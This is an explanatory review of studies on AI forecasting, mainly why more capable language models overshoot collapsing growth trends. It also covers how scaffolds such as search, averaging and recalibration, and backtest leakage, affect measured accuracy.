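Penalty = 0.1 × (forecast − result) if the result is lower than the forecast

Penalty = 0.9 × (result − forecast) if the result is higher

On the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between ECI and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 for turn 90 to −0.57 for turn 270. The correlation at the 10th percentile hardly changed. At the 90th percentile, overshooting is penalised only a ninth as much per unit as undershooting, but exponential projections can overshoot by a factor of thousands.

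Stronger models gave wider ranges, so they were not simply more overconfident. For turn 270, on average only 61% of results fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%, so by this measure the calibration of the upper tail improved with capability, although Merrill and colleagues describe that tail as miscalibrated. Accuracy still got worse with capability because the overshoots were so large.

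All the models may also have given too little weight to collapse. Lee and colleagues report that, at the longest horizons, about half of treasury results fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts. People might not do better. In a small pilot, ten people answered 24 such questions, and their average forecast scored about the same as spreading probability evenly over the available ranges.

### Simulated epidemics and a control

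To find out whether accelerating growth was the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered:

New infections per day = β × S × I / N

S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections rise by about the same percentage every day. On a random day between 70 and 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases then peak and decline. The models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

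For the epidemics, the correlation between ECI and accuracy was −0.62. It was +0.61 in a control with steady, linear growth and the same kind of sudden drop, and +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so sudden drops alone do not make stronger models do worse. The paper's results for the first control are inconsistent, with +0.52 reported in one appendix and a null result in another. None of these results is negative, so the contrast with the epidemics holds.

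Merrill and colleagues did not test series in which accelerating growth continues, and they expected no reversal there. If their explanation is right, stronger models should have an advantage on such series, and whether they do worse overall depends on how often growth breaks. It broke in every simulated epidemic, and a model given only rising numbers had no way to predict the break. The −0.62 is therefore good evidence about what causes the large errors, but weaker evidence that stronger models have worse judgement.

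### Model size and post-training in the Llama family

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than capability. Merrill and colleagues therefore also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each with and without post-training. Models without post-training don't reliably follow instructions, so they gave each model a series of numbers and let it continue the series ten times. They did this for 100 new simulated epidemics and 100 linear series without a drop, and calculated CRPS from the spread of the ten continuations.

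These are the errors 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

| Model | Epidemics: median CRPS | Epidemics: trimmed mean CRPS | Linear series: median CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

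Greater model size and post-training each increased errors in forecasting epidemics, and together they increased them far more. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the median error, but it made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, it did so in 63% of epidemics, and the median error also rose sharply. There was no clear effect when the forecast was for only 16 days ahead.

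The trimmed mean for the largest model is absurdly high, given that the simulated populations had at most a million people. A user who knew the population could remove the worst errors by capping the forecasts. But the larger post-trained model also did worse on typical series, with a median error 100 times that of the smaller one.

Comparing the two base models gives better evidence about the effect of size than the leaderboards do, because both came from the same developer and neither had been post-trained. The effect of post-training is harder to interpret, because Meta combined training on instructions, human preferences, safety and formatting, and has not released the intermediate models needed to tell which of these is responsible.

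### Epidemics, house prices and inflation

The reversal also appeared in several sets of real data, which Merrill and colleagues again presented as unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation of accuracy with ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices, from the end of 2005 | 19 cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
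| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles cases, 1928 to 1962 | 1,339 seasons in individual states | 2 weeks | +0.64 | 0.33 to 0.85 |
| US measles cases, 1928 to 1962 | the same | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the first three datasets because a growth trend had ended in each. Any model that expected house prices to keep rising will score badly when tested on prices that were about to crash. Such data can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users would encounter it.

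The measles data are a fairer test because they include every pre-vaccine season with adequate records, mild or severe. Stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead, lost their advantage by eight weeks, and did worse from twelve weeks on. The evidence is not very precise, since the interval at sixteen weeks almost reaches zero.

Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent seasons and +0.22 for severe epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither was statistically significant. The second test included only seven models, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. Merrill and colleagues suggest that influenza grows too slowly to cause large overshoots. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the failure is harder to predict, because a user would have to know how fast growth must be before stronger models do worse.

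### Telling the model what the numbers are

A ministry would normally tell a model that it was forecasting food prices. In the experiments, labels like this helped in some domains but not others. When the prompt named the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices rose by 0.86 and became positive. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation.

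The improvement on COVID-19 may partly reflect memory. A model that knows the country and date may remember when the wave peaked, and a more capable model probably remembers more. Such memories would not help it forecast a new epidemic. When the prompt used a vaguer label that revealed less, saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease, the measles correlation 16 weeks ahead went from −0.45 to −0.27.

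The models could recognise the hyperinflations. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in each country's economy, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still forecast that the trend would continue. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

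The model already had the information but did not report it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in three other models. Small classifiers trained to read probabilities from a model's internal activity gave substantially better calibrated forecasts than the model itself gave. The questions were not about runaway growth, so the parallel is only suggestive.

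Adding a general warning that the current trend "may or may not continue" made little difference for COVID-19 and hyperinflation, where the correlations were still −0.60 and −0.50, but it weakened the correlation for house prices to −0.26.

### How the choice of score reverses the result

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. To rule out question type as the reason, Merrill and colleagues took the five-percentile forecasts for the quantities that can collapse and used each to calculate the probability that the result would exceed a threshold. Performance on these forecasts had a correlation with ECI of +0.50 when scored with Brier at that one threshold, but −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

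Both can be true. Suppose ten towns each have an outbreak, and weekly cases end up at 150 in eight of them and fall to 50 in the other two. For every town, a weaker model gives a 50% chance of 50 cases and a 50% chance of 150. A stronger model gives a 20% chance of 50 cases and an 80% chance of 1,000.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of more than 100 cases | 50% | 80% |
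| Brier score at a threshold of 100 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Brier score at a threshold of 500 | 0 | 0.64 |
| CRPS, in cases | 25 | 560 |

The stronger model correctly predicts that 80% of towns will have more than 100 cases, so its Brier score at that threshold is better. But it also gives an 80% chance of more than 500 cases, which never happens. CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, and the thresholds between 150 and 1,000 contribute 544 of the stronger model's total of 560.

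The right score for the ministry depends on its decision. If it will release grain from its reserves whenever prices rise by more than 10%, it needs an accurate probability at that threshold, and the stronger model is more useful. If it buys grain in proportion to the forecast, a forecast that is a hundred times too high would lead it to buy a hundred times too much.

Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts with CRPS or with Brier at several high thresholds. Their measles results suggest that using Brier scores could still miss the problem. Stronger models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their worse CRPS scores therefore probably came mostly from thresholds above the outcomes of nearly all actual seasons. Stronger models forecast better within the normal range but were worse at ruling out impossibly high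 numbers.

### Whether a few huge misses decide the result

Rank correlations limit the influence of a model with an unusually bad average, but a few extreme forecasts can still change a model's rank because each average is a mean. Five models had a mean CRPS above 100,000 cases on measles 20 weeks ahead, while three Mistral models averaged around 400 at similar horizons. A small number of extreme forecasts probably produced the five high averages, since typical errors of 100,000 cases a week in a single state are hard to believe.

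A few examples can change a ranking based on CRPS. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compares training methods on five datasets. On one dataset, one method had the worse average but scored slightly better once the researchers removed the worst 2% of examples.

The Llama medians show that large misses explain at most part of stronger models' worse results on simulated epidemics. The published correlations for the 29-model comparison all use means. Recalculating them from the existing forecasts, with medians or on a logarithmic scale, would show whether stronger models typically do worse or only fail badly more often.

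The researchers did make several other checks:

- **Differences between developers.** After they adjusted for developer, the correlation on the game quantities that can collapse strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76. Among ten OpenAI models it was −0.80.
- **Near-duplicate models.** When they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation was −0.68 on the games at turn 270 and −0.53 on measles at 16 weeks.
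- **Reliance on one developer.** Leaving out any single developer never changed the sign. But without Mistral's three models the measles correlation weakened from −0.40 to −0.20, and two of those three are the same model under different names.

The game result is therefore fairly secure, while the measles result depends more on which models took part.

Limited reasoning is another possible weakness. The researchers set reasoning to minimal for most models on the epidemic, housing and inflation data, and stronger models might have noticed that growth could not last if they had reasoned for longer. But in the games, where models used their default settings, there was no sign that reasoning removed the effect. Among the 11 models that reasoned before answering, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models, though with so few models the difference between the two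 figures means little.

Merrill and colleagues also reran three of the strongest models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series. The models' errors on forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead barely changed, and the overall correlation moved by less than 0.03, though GPT-5.1 improved at 8 and 12 weeks. The test covered only three models and one dataset, so it doesn't show whether extended reasoning would improve forecasts of house prices or inflation.

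### When longer reasoning makes judgement worse

More reasoning usually helps on live forecasting questions, as the paired bots on FutureEval showed, but it can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to find out when. The task closest to forecasting asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated at 0.73 with the real grades, and several other habits had little or no correlation.

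As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions of students' grades depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely corrected the problem. A ministry could likewise include past cases and their outcomes in its prompts.

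Models also did worse on questions containing irrelevant material when they reasoned for longer. The researchers asked trivial questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, and added unrelated statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to between 85% and 90% with more. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30%, but the researchers measured this by ranking its answers to the same question by length. A model may write a long answer because it is already confused, so the length may not have caused the errors.

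Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which suggests that increasing model size and lengthening reasoning cause different failures.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify the confidence levels that experts had assigned to statements about the climate. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% with a moderate reasoning budget, then recovered to 41.7% with the largest, slightly better than with no reasoning. On a similar task about causes of cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to about 62% with it. These results come from one model and measure how well it guesses experts' labels, which is different from calibration.

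Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning gave most of the 14 models tested little or no gain in accuracy on factual questions, and led GPT-5 mini to make more false claims.

Results on numerical forecasts of real events are more encouraging. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and asked for ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of ranges that contained the answer from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78%, and fell to 76% at high effort, a drop that could easily be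 chance.

### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the Merrill study on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. The closest test is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same game engine and also asked for five percentiles, up to 300 turns ahead. It tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all with reasoning switched on. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many benchmarks.

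More capable models forecast better. The rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance was +0.84 when models saw the whole world, +0.67 when they saw it from one civilisation's position, and +0.92 under unfamiliar rules.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the scoring penalised huge overshoots much less. Li and colleagues put treasury and population on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 150, a forecast of 10 million is about six times as bad as a forecast of 1,000 on that scale, but nearly 12,000 times as bad on an ordinary one. They also capped how bad a model's score could be in any one world. In addition, they changed the game to make peace more common, which may have made collapses rarer. The newer models may have stopped overshooting, or they may still overshoot in ways the scoring hid.

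Qin and Andriushchenko also found that newer generations of models did better, giving ranges that contained the answer more often. They also used a logarithmic score to keep questions with large numbers from dominating the average, but counting how often the answer fell inside the range already ignores how far a forecast missed. All 11 of their models were overconfident, and their ranges missed most often when the answer was a large number. For answers above 100,000, most models' ranges contained the answer less than 65% of the time.

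Li and colleagues found a related kind of overshooting. They changed something in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury, and asked models how the future would differ. Nearly all the models did worse than a prediction of no effect would have, largely because they predicted too much change. More capable models were more accurate, and Claude Opus 5 roughly matched a prediction of no effect. This is progress, but forecasts at that level would not yet be useful to a ministry that wants to know how a tariff cut would affect bread prices.

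Targeted training might prevent stronger models from doing worse on these tasks. *EpiLLM* (2025) adapted small models to forecast epidemics by training them on data from France and Italy. Within the GPT-2 and Gemma families, larger models made consistently smaller errors. But the study scored single-number forecasts and did not compare the same models with and without the training. A direct test would need to train models of several sizes on series in which the growth trend sometimes breaks.

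## Experiments that add search, ensembles or recalibration to a fixed model

Tournaments measure how well whole systems forecast, but not how much each part contributes. Researchers test this by keeping the model fixed and adding or removing one part of its scaffold at a time. Search has produced the most dependable gains in these experiments. Averaging several forecasts and recalibrating the result have usually helped too, but less than search and not for every model. Most of the evidence comes from backtests, which can exaggerate the value of search because a model may find articles that reveal the answer.

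### The forecasting pipeline step by step

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system around OpenAI's GPT-4 that many later ones resemble. It works in six steps:

1. A model writes search queries from the question. It also splits the question into smaller ones and writes queries for those. For an election, the direct queries find polls, and the smaller questions lead to articles on campaign money and the economy.
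2. Software sends the queries to two news services and asks only for articles published between the day the question opened and the day of the forecast.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the software drops those with low ratings.
4. GPT-3.5 summarises the remaining articles, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the prompt.
5. The forecasting model restates the question, lists reasons why the event might or might not happen, weighs them and gives a first probability. It then considers whether it is overconfident and how often similar events have happened, and adjusts the number.
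6. The system makes six forecasts and combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that gives less influence to extreme values. Three forecasts come from ordinary GPT-4 with different prompts, and three from a version fine-tuned on past forecasts that had beaten the human crowd.

Many later systems add a seventh step, recalibration. Halawi and colleagues tried it and found no benefit, because their combined forecasts were already well calibrated.

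The system had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 questions that opened after the models' training data ended. The combined forecasts of the people on the sites the questions came from scored 0.149. Without the fine-tuned model, the system scored 0.186. Without either the fine-tuned model or retrieval, it scored 0.206, almost the same as the 0.208 that GPT-4 scored with a simple prompt and no articles. Retrieval therefore accounts for about 0.020 of the 0.029 improvement, and the elaborate prompts for very little.

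*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question independently, each a separate run of a model that can search. A supervisor, another run of a model, looks for disagreements between the agents and searches for facts that would settle them. A formula then recalibrates the result.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) added a running record of the evidence. At each step, the model in the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) writes down its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open, then chooses what to look up next. Each run takes up to ten steps, and the system averages five independent runs.

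These are the Brier scores with and without each part. The rows use different questions, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Part removed | Study | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Halawi and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| All search | Alur and colleagues | 0.1140 | 0.1230 |
| Agentic search, leaving one-shot search | Alur and colleagues | 0.1140 | 0.1174 |
| Nine of the ten forecasts | Alur and colleagues | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |
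| The supervisor, leaving a plain average | Alur and colleagues | 0.1125 | 0.1140 |
| The evidence record, on market questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Murphy | 0.025 | 0.045 |

Murphy reports the Brier Index, so the last row is a conversion. Its scores are low partly because the prompts included the market price.

### Agentic search and one-shot search

In one-shot search, the researcher fixes the procedure in advance. In the test by Alur and colleagues, the model wrote a few queries, typically three, and then forecast from the results. In agentic search, the model reads the first results and decides what to look for next. For example, a model forecasting bread prices might see a mention of a wheat export ban and then search for details of the ban, which it couldn't do in one-shot search.

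Alur and colleagues tried both methods with two commercial search providers on 498 ForecastBench questions. Agentic search improved the Brier score from 0.1217 to 0.1182 with the weaker provider and from 0.1174 to 0.1140 with the stronger one, a gain of about 0.0034 each time. Switching to the stronger provider improved the score slightly more, by about 0.0043. Agentic search also allowed more queries, so part of its advantage may come from reading more rather than from choosing better.

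One-shot search with the weaker provider scored barely better than no search (0.1230). This may be why some earlier studies, including the first results from Karger and colleagues, found that search didn't help.

Search made a larger difference on the 76 questions from prediction markets, where the score improved from 0.116 to 0.085. It helped almost as much when the prompt included the market price, improving the score from 0.103 to 0.075, a gain of 0.028 compared with 0.031 without the price. These results give little support to Alur and colleagues' argument that giving the model the market price greatly reduces the benefit of search because the price already reflects the news.

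The most striking result came from a live test in August 2025, on 64 markets that closed within days. The system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search was worse than always answering 50% would have earned, so the model must often have been confidently wrong.

The choice of questions may explain much of that gap. A market on whether something will happen by December closes in August mainly if it has already happened, and a model with no recent news would have given that a low probability. For 1,750 markets that were still open, the researchers could only compare forecasts with market prices. Search reduced the average squared difference from 0.091 to 0.052, a clear but much smaller improvement.

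Search can also make forecasts worse. *TimeSeek*, by Shastri, Mostafa and Lee, tested ten leading models with and without web search on 150 prediction markets, at five points in each market's life. Search raised every model's overall skill score by 0.14 to 0.59, but lowered the score in 12% of the combinations of model and time point.

All these experiments leave the model unchanged, unlike the work of Ye and colleagues, who trained a model to search better.

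### Keeping a record of the evidence

Long searches fill a model's prompt with material, much of it irrelevant. BLF's record is meant to keep the important points easy to find. To test it, Murphy ran the same agent with and without the record on 400 ForecastBench questions, using three models. A higher Brier Index means more accurate forecasts.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
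|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The record helped both Gemini models, mostly on market questions, but not GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why, but part of the reason may be that the record made the Gemini models' repeated forecasts more consistent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between five runs on a market question fell from 9 percentage points to 3, while for GPT-5.4 it rose slightly. The record may also have helped the Gemini models write better search queries, but this experiment could not test that.

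In BLF, the model updates a probability by writing a new number. Despite the method's name, it does not apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Murphy also tested, on 80 questions, a version that applies the rule. After each search, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it were not. Software then used the two ratings to update the probability.

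The best formal version had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for BLF and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone. It worked best when each set of results was given about a third of its full weight, probably because articles often repeat one another and the formula treats each as new evidence.

### Why averaging helps only when errors differ

Averaging is the cheapest addition, since it only requires asking again. For any one question, its effect follows from an exact formula:

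Brier score of the average = average of the Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 equals the variance of the two forecasts. If both models had given 70%, averaging would not have improved the score.

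The average is therefore never worse than a typical member of the group, but it can be much worse than the best member. In Murphy's example, BLF forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One of the five runs included the inference that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and its final forecast was 28%. The other four averaged about 64%, and the combined forecast was 57%. The name did not appear, so the combined forecast scored 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the 28% forecast.

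In tests by Alur and colleagues, the first five forecasts provided most of the benefit, and increasing the number to 15 added only a modest gain. Repeated runs of one model differ in the information they retrieve and the details they use, but they share any errors built into the model.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes are similar too. If k forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

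Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between language models' forecasting errors. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives this figure as 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models grows. At a correlation of 0.2, three models would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

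Combining disease forecasts also helps less when the models make similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the models that US health authorities combined to forecast COVID-19 cases from 2020 to 2022. The combined forecast was 34% more accurate than a simple baseline. The improvement could have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. But the models fell into a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95.

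A forecaster with unusual errors can therefore be worth including even if others are more accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues looked for the best combinations of models on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournaments. xAI's Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to these combinations because its forecasts were less similar to those of other leading models. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, included Grok for the same reason.

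Combining a system's forecasts with human forecasts can work even better, because people and the system make different mistakes. On a harder set of market questions, the AIA Forecaster alone had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had a score of 0.111. A weighted combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. Halawi and colleagues gave their weaker system a fifth of the weight and improved slightly on the human crowd's score, from 0.149 to 0.146.

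Averaging a forecaster equally with a weaker one helps only if the second is not too much weaker. If their errors are independent, the average beats the first forecaster alone as long as the second's typical error is less than 73% larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the second's typical error must be less than 13% larger. As a group of language models grows, the added models soon fall too far behind the best to help. This may be why teams that included more than the best ten bots did worse in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

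Instead of averaging the forecasts, a model can read them all and judge between them. When Alur and colleagues tried this without further search, the result was worse than a plain average (0.1168 against 0.1140) because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervisor model beat the average by 0.0015 when it searched for missing facts and changed the forecast only if it was highly confident, but a gain this small may not carry over to other systems. In a preliminary test, Murphy gave a similar supervisor the reasoning from BLF's runs, and it did worse than averaging.

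### Recalibration with Platt scaling

Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious. If two agents each find a different piece of evidence for an event and each gives it 70%, their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces would give a higher probability. Alur and colleagues also found that single forecasts were too cautious, for example 60% where about 85% was justified. They suspect this comes from post-training.

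The most common correction is Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability and p′ the adjusted one. Researchers usually fit a and b to past forecasts whose outcomes they know. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. The term b shifts all forecasts up or down.

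Alur and colleagues set b to 0 and a to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid fitting the formula to their test questions. For a forecast of 70%, the odds are 7 to 3 and their logarithm is 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. This improves the Brier score if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

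With the correction, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 (lower is better), which is 0.0049 better than with the supervisor alone and 0.0064 better than a plain average. When the researchers instead fitted the formula to Halawi and colleagues' questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set of questions still improved forecasts on another, though by less.

Metaculus measured a larger effect from Platt scaling on bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The gain on yes-or-no questions is about as large as the best ForecastBench models' improvement over a year, though the questions were different.

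Recalibration has not always helped. Halawi and colleagues found no improvement from methods that sort forecasts into groups or fit a flexible curve. Murphy tested Platt scaling on BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear gain. BLF tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions about French temperatures, and one formula can't correct both. Adjusting each source separately did not clearly help either.

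These results are compatible if recalibration mainly helps systems that make a consistent mistake. The direction of the mistake matters as much as its size. All five models in Nel's test on Kalshi questions looked overconfident, and setting a above 1 would make such models' forecasts worse. A ministry would need a record of its own system's forecasts and their outcomes before choosing a formula.

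### Prompts and search providers

Rewriting the prompt is even cheaper than averaging, but it has achieved less. Metaculus used software to search for better prompts and tried one of them with GPT-4.1 in its fall 2025 tournament. The bot averaged 2.76 points a question over about 350 questions, while the same model with the standard prompt averaged 4.71. The new prompt had looked better in development, but there the software compared forecasts with those of Metaculus's human community, and closer agreement with the community does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

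The spring 2026 results complicate this. Metaculus again entered GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt, and it came seventh of 65 in-house bots with 6.8 points, just ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at standard effort. GPT-5.1 at high effort came first with 11.3. A good prompt may therefore make an older model competitive with some newer ones, but GPT-4.1's score is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 10.6, and these results don't show that a prompt can raise a weak model to the level of the best.

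Metaculus has also compared search providers over several seasons, and the best one has changed each time. In spring 2026, it ran eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots with different search setups. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points and the one using AskNews averaged 3.2, with intervals several points wide. The bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the one using AskNews.

This last result suggests the test was too small to detect useful differences, since much larger experiments show that search helps. It therefore doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues, who found a consistent difference between their two providers. For a ministry choosing a provider, coverage of its own country's news is probably a better guide than the rankings.

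### How backtests go wrong

In a backtest, researchers have to hide from the model everything that happened after the simulated forecast date. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. In feature leakage, the material supplied to the model contains later information. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training.

Web pages often cause feature leakage because publishers edit them. A page dated March may include an update from June. Alur and colleagues describe a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" could return an article stating that it had, even after the researcher told the search provider to exclude later articles.

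Search rankings can leak information about an event's outcome even when every article was published before the event. Search engines may rank old pages partly by how much people have read or linked to them since. If a little-known candidate won an election, a search limited to the months before it might put profiles of that candidate near the top. Each article would pass a date check, but the prominence of those profiles would be a clue to who won.

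Forecast dates can also leak information about the answer if researchers space them evenly up to the day a question closed, because a question such as "Will this happen by December?" closes early only if the event happens. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by basing the dates on the deadline announced in advance.

Some researchers have tried to prevent parametric leakage by telling a model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date, but this doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore what they knew and models that really didn't know it. Using only questions from after the training data ends is safer, but Murphy cautions that developers may have added newer material in post-training.

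Murphy used four defences against leaks from search: a search engine with a date filter, a second model to remove results that mentioned later events, data tools that stopped at the forecast date, and a block on websites that might show the answer. According to a third model, which checked 2,272 search results, the second model had removed 320 of the 341 results that contained leaks, but also 577 harmless ones. Only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster contained a leak. But a single leak can settle a question, and 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one.

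### Claims of parity that leakage weakened

In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that their system, FiveThirtyNine, forecast better than the crowd on Metaculus. On 177 past questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd. This tiny lead depended on Platt scaling, which the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Critics also thought that its news search had probably returned articles published after the forecast dates, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result. FutureSearch raised similar concerns about leakage in two other 2024 papers, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* and *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*.

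Alur and colleagues made a stronger case with the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.1076 on ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters (lower is better). It stayed ahead when the researchers recalibrated the human forecasts as well. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every forecast that their leak detector flagged worsened the score by 0.0002. Assigning a 50% probability to the questions most suspected of leakage worsened it by 0.0007, much less than the 0.0034 lead over superforecasters.

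However, the detector caught only 16 of the 25 real leaks in a manual check of 502 search records, and it could not detect leaks through search rankings. The live test, which can't leak, had too few questions to distinguish the system's performance from the market price's, and it did not include superforecasters. Metaculus judged this the most careful of the parity claims but still not conclusive. The near ties in live tournaments in 2026 came from later systems, so those results don't confirm that AI had already caught up in 2024 or 2025.

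The same caution applies to comparisons between AI systems. BLF had a Brier Index of 73.3 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system. But Cassi submitted its forecasts before the events and Murphy ran BLF afterwards, so any remaining leaked information about the outcomes could have helped only BLF.

Leakage is less of a problem when both versions of a system are given the same material, as in the tests of averaging and recalibration. It matters most for tests of search, because only the version with search can find leaked articles. The live results show that search helps, but backtest estimates of how much it helps are less certain.

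### Whether stronger models need less help

As models improve, a scaffold could help less because they need it less, or help more because they use it better. The effect probably depends on the part of the scaffold. Even a very capable model will have an information gap without search, because its training data doesn't cover later events. The other parts mostly reduce the reporting gap by organising evidence or correcting probabilities, which a stronger model might learn to do without them.

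Murphy's experiment gives some support to the idea that more capable models benefit less from an evidence record. GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models without the record, and adding it brought no improvement. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained at least as much as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so the benefit didn't consistently shrink as capability rose, and three models are too few to show a trend.

The experiment does show that the best choice of model can depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 did best of the three models without the record but worst with it, scoring 70.8 against 72.3 for Gemini 3 Flash and 73.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

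Weak models can also appear to gain a lot for reasons unrelated to judgement. In earlier tests, Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions without the record and on 82% with it. The software counted a missing forecast as 50%, so the record improved the score largely by getting the model to submit forecasts. Murphy therefore left these results out of the main comparison. Studies that don't report how often a model fails to answer may overstate how much scaffolds help weaker models.

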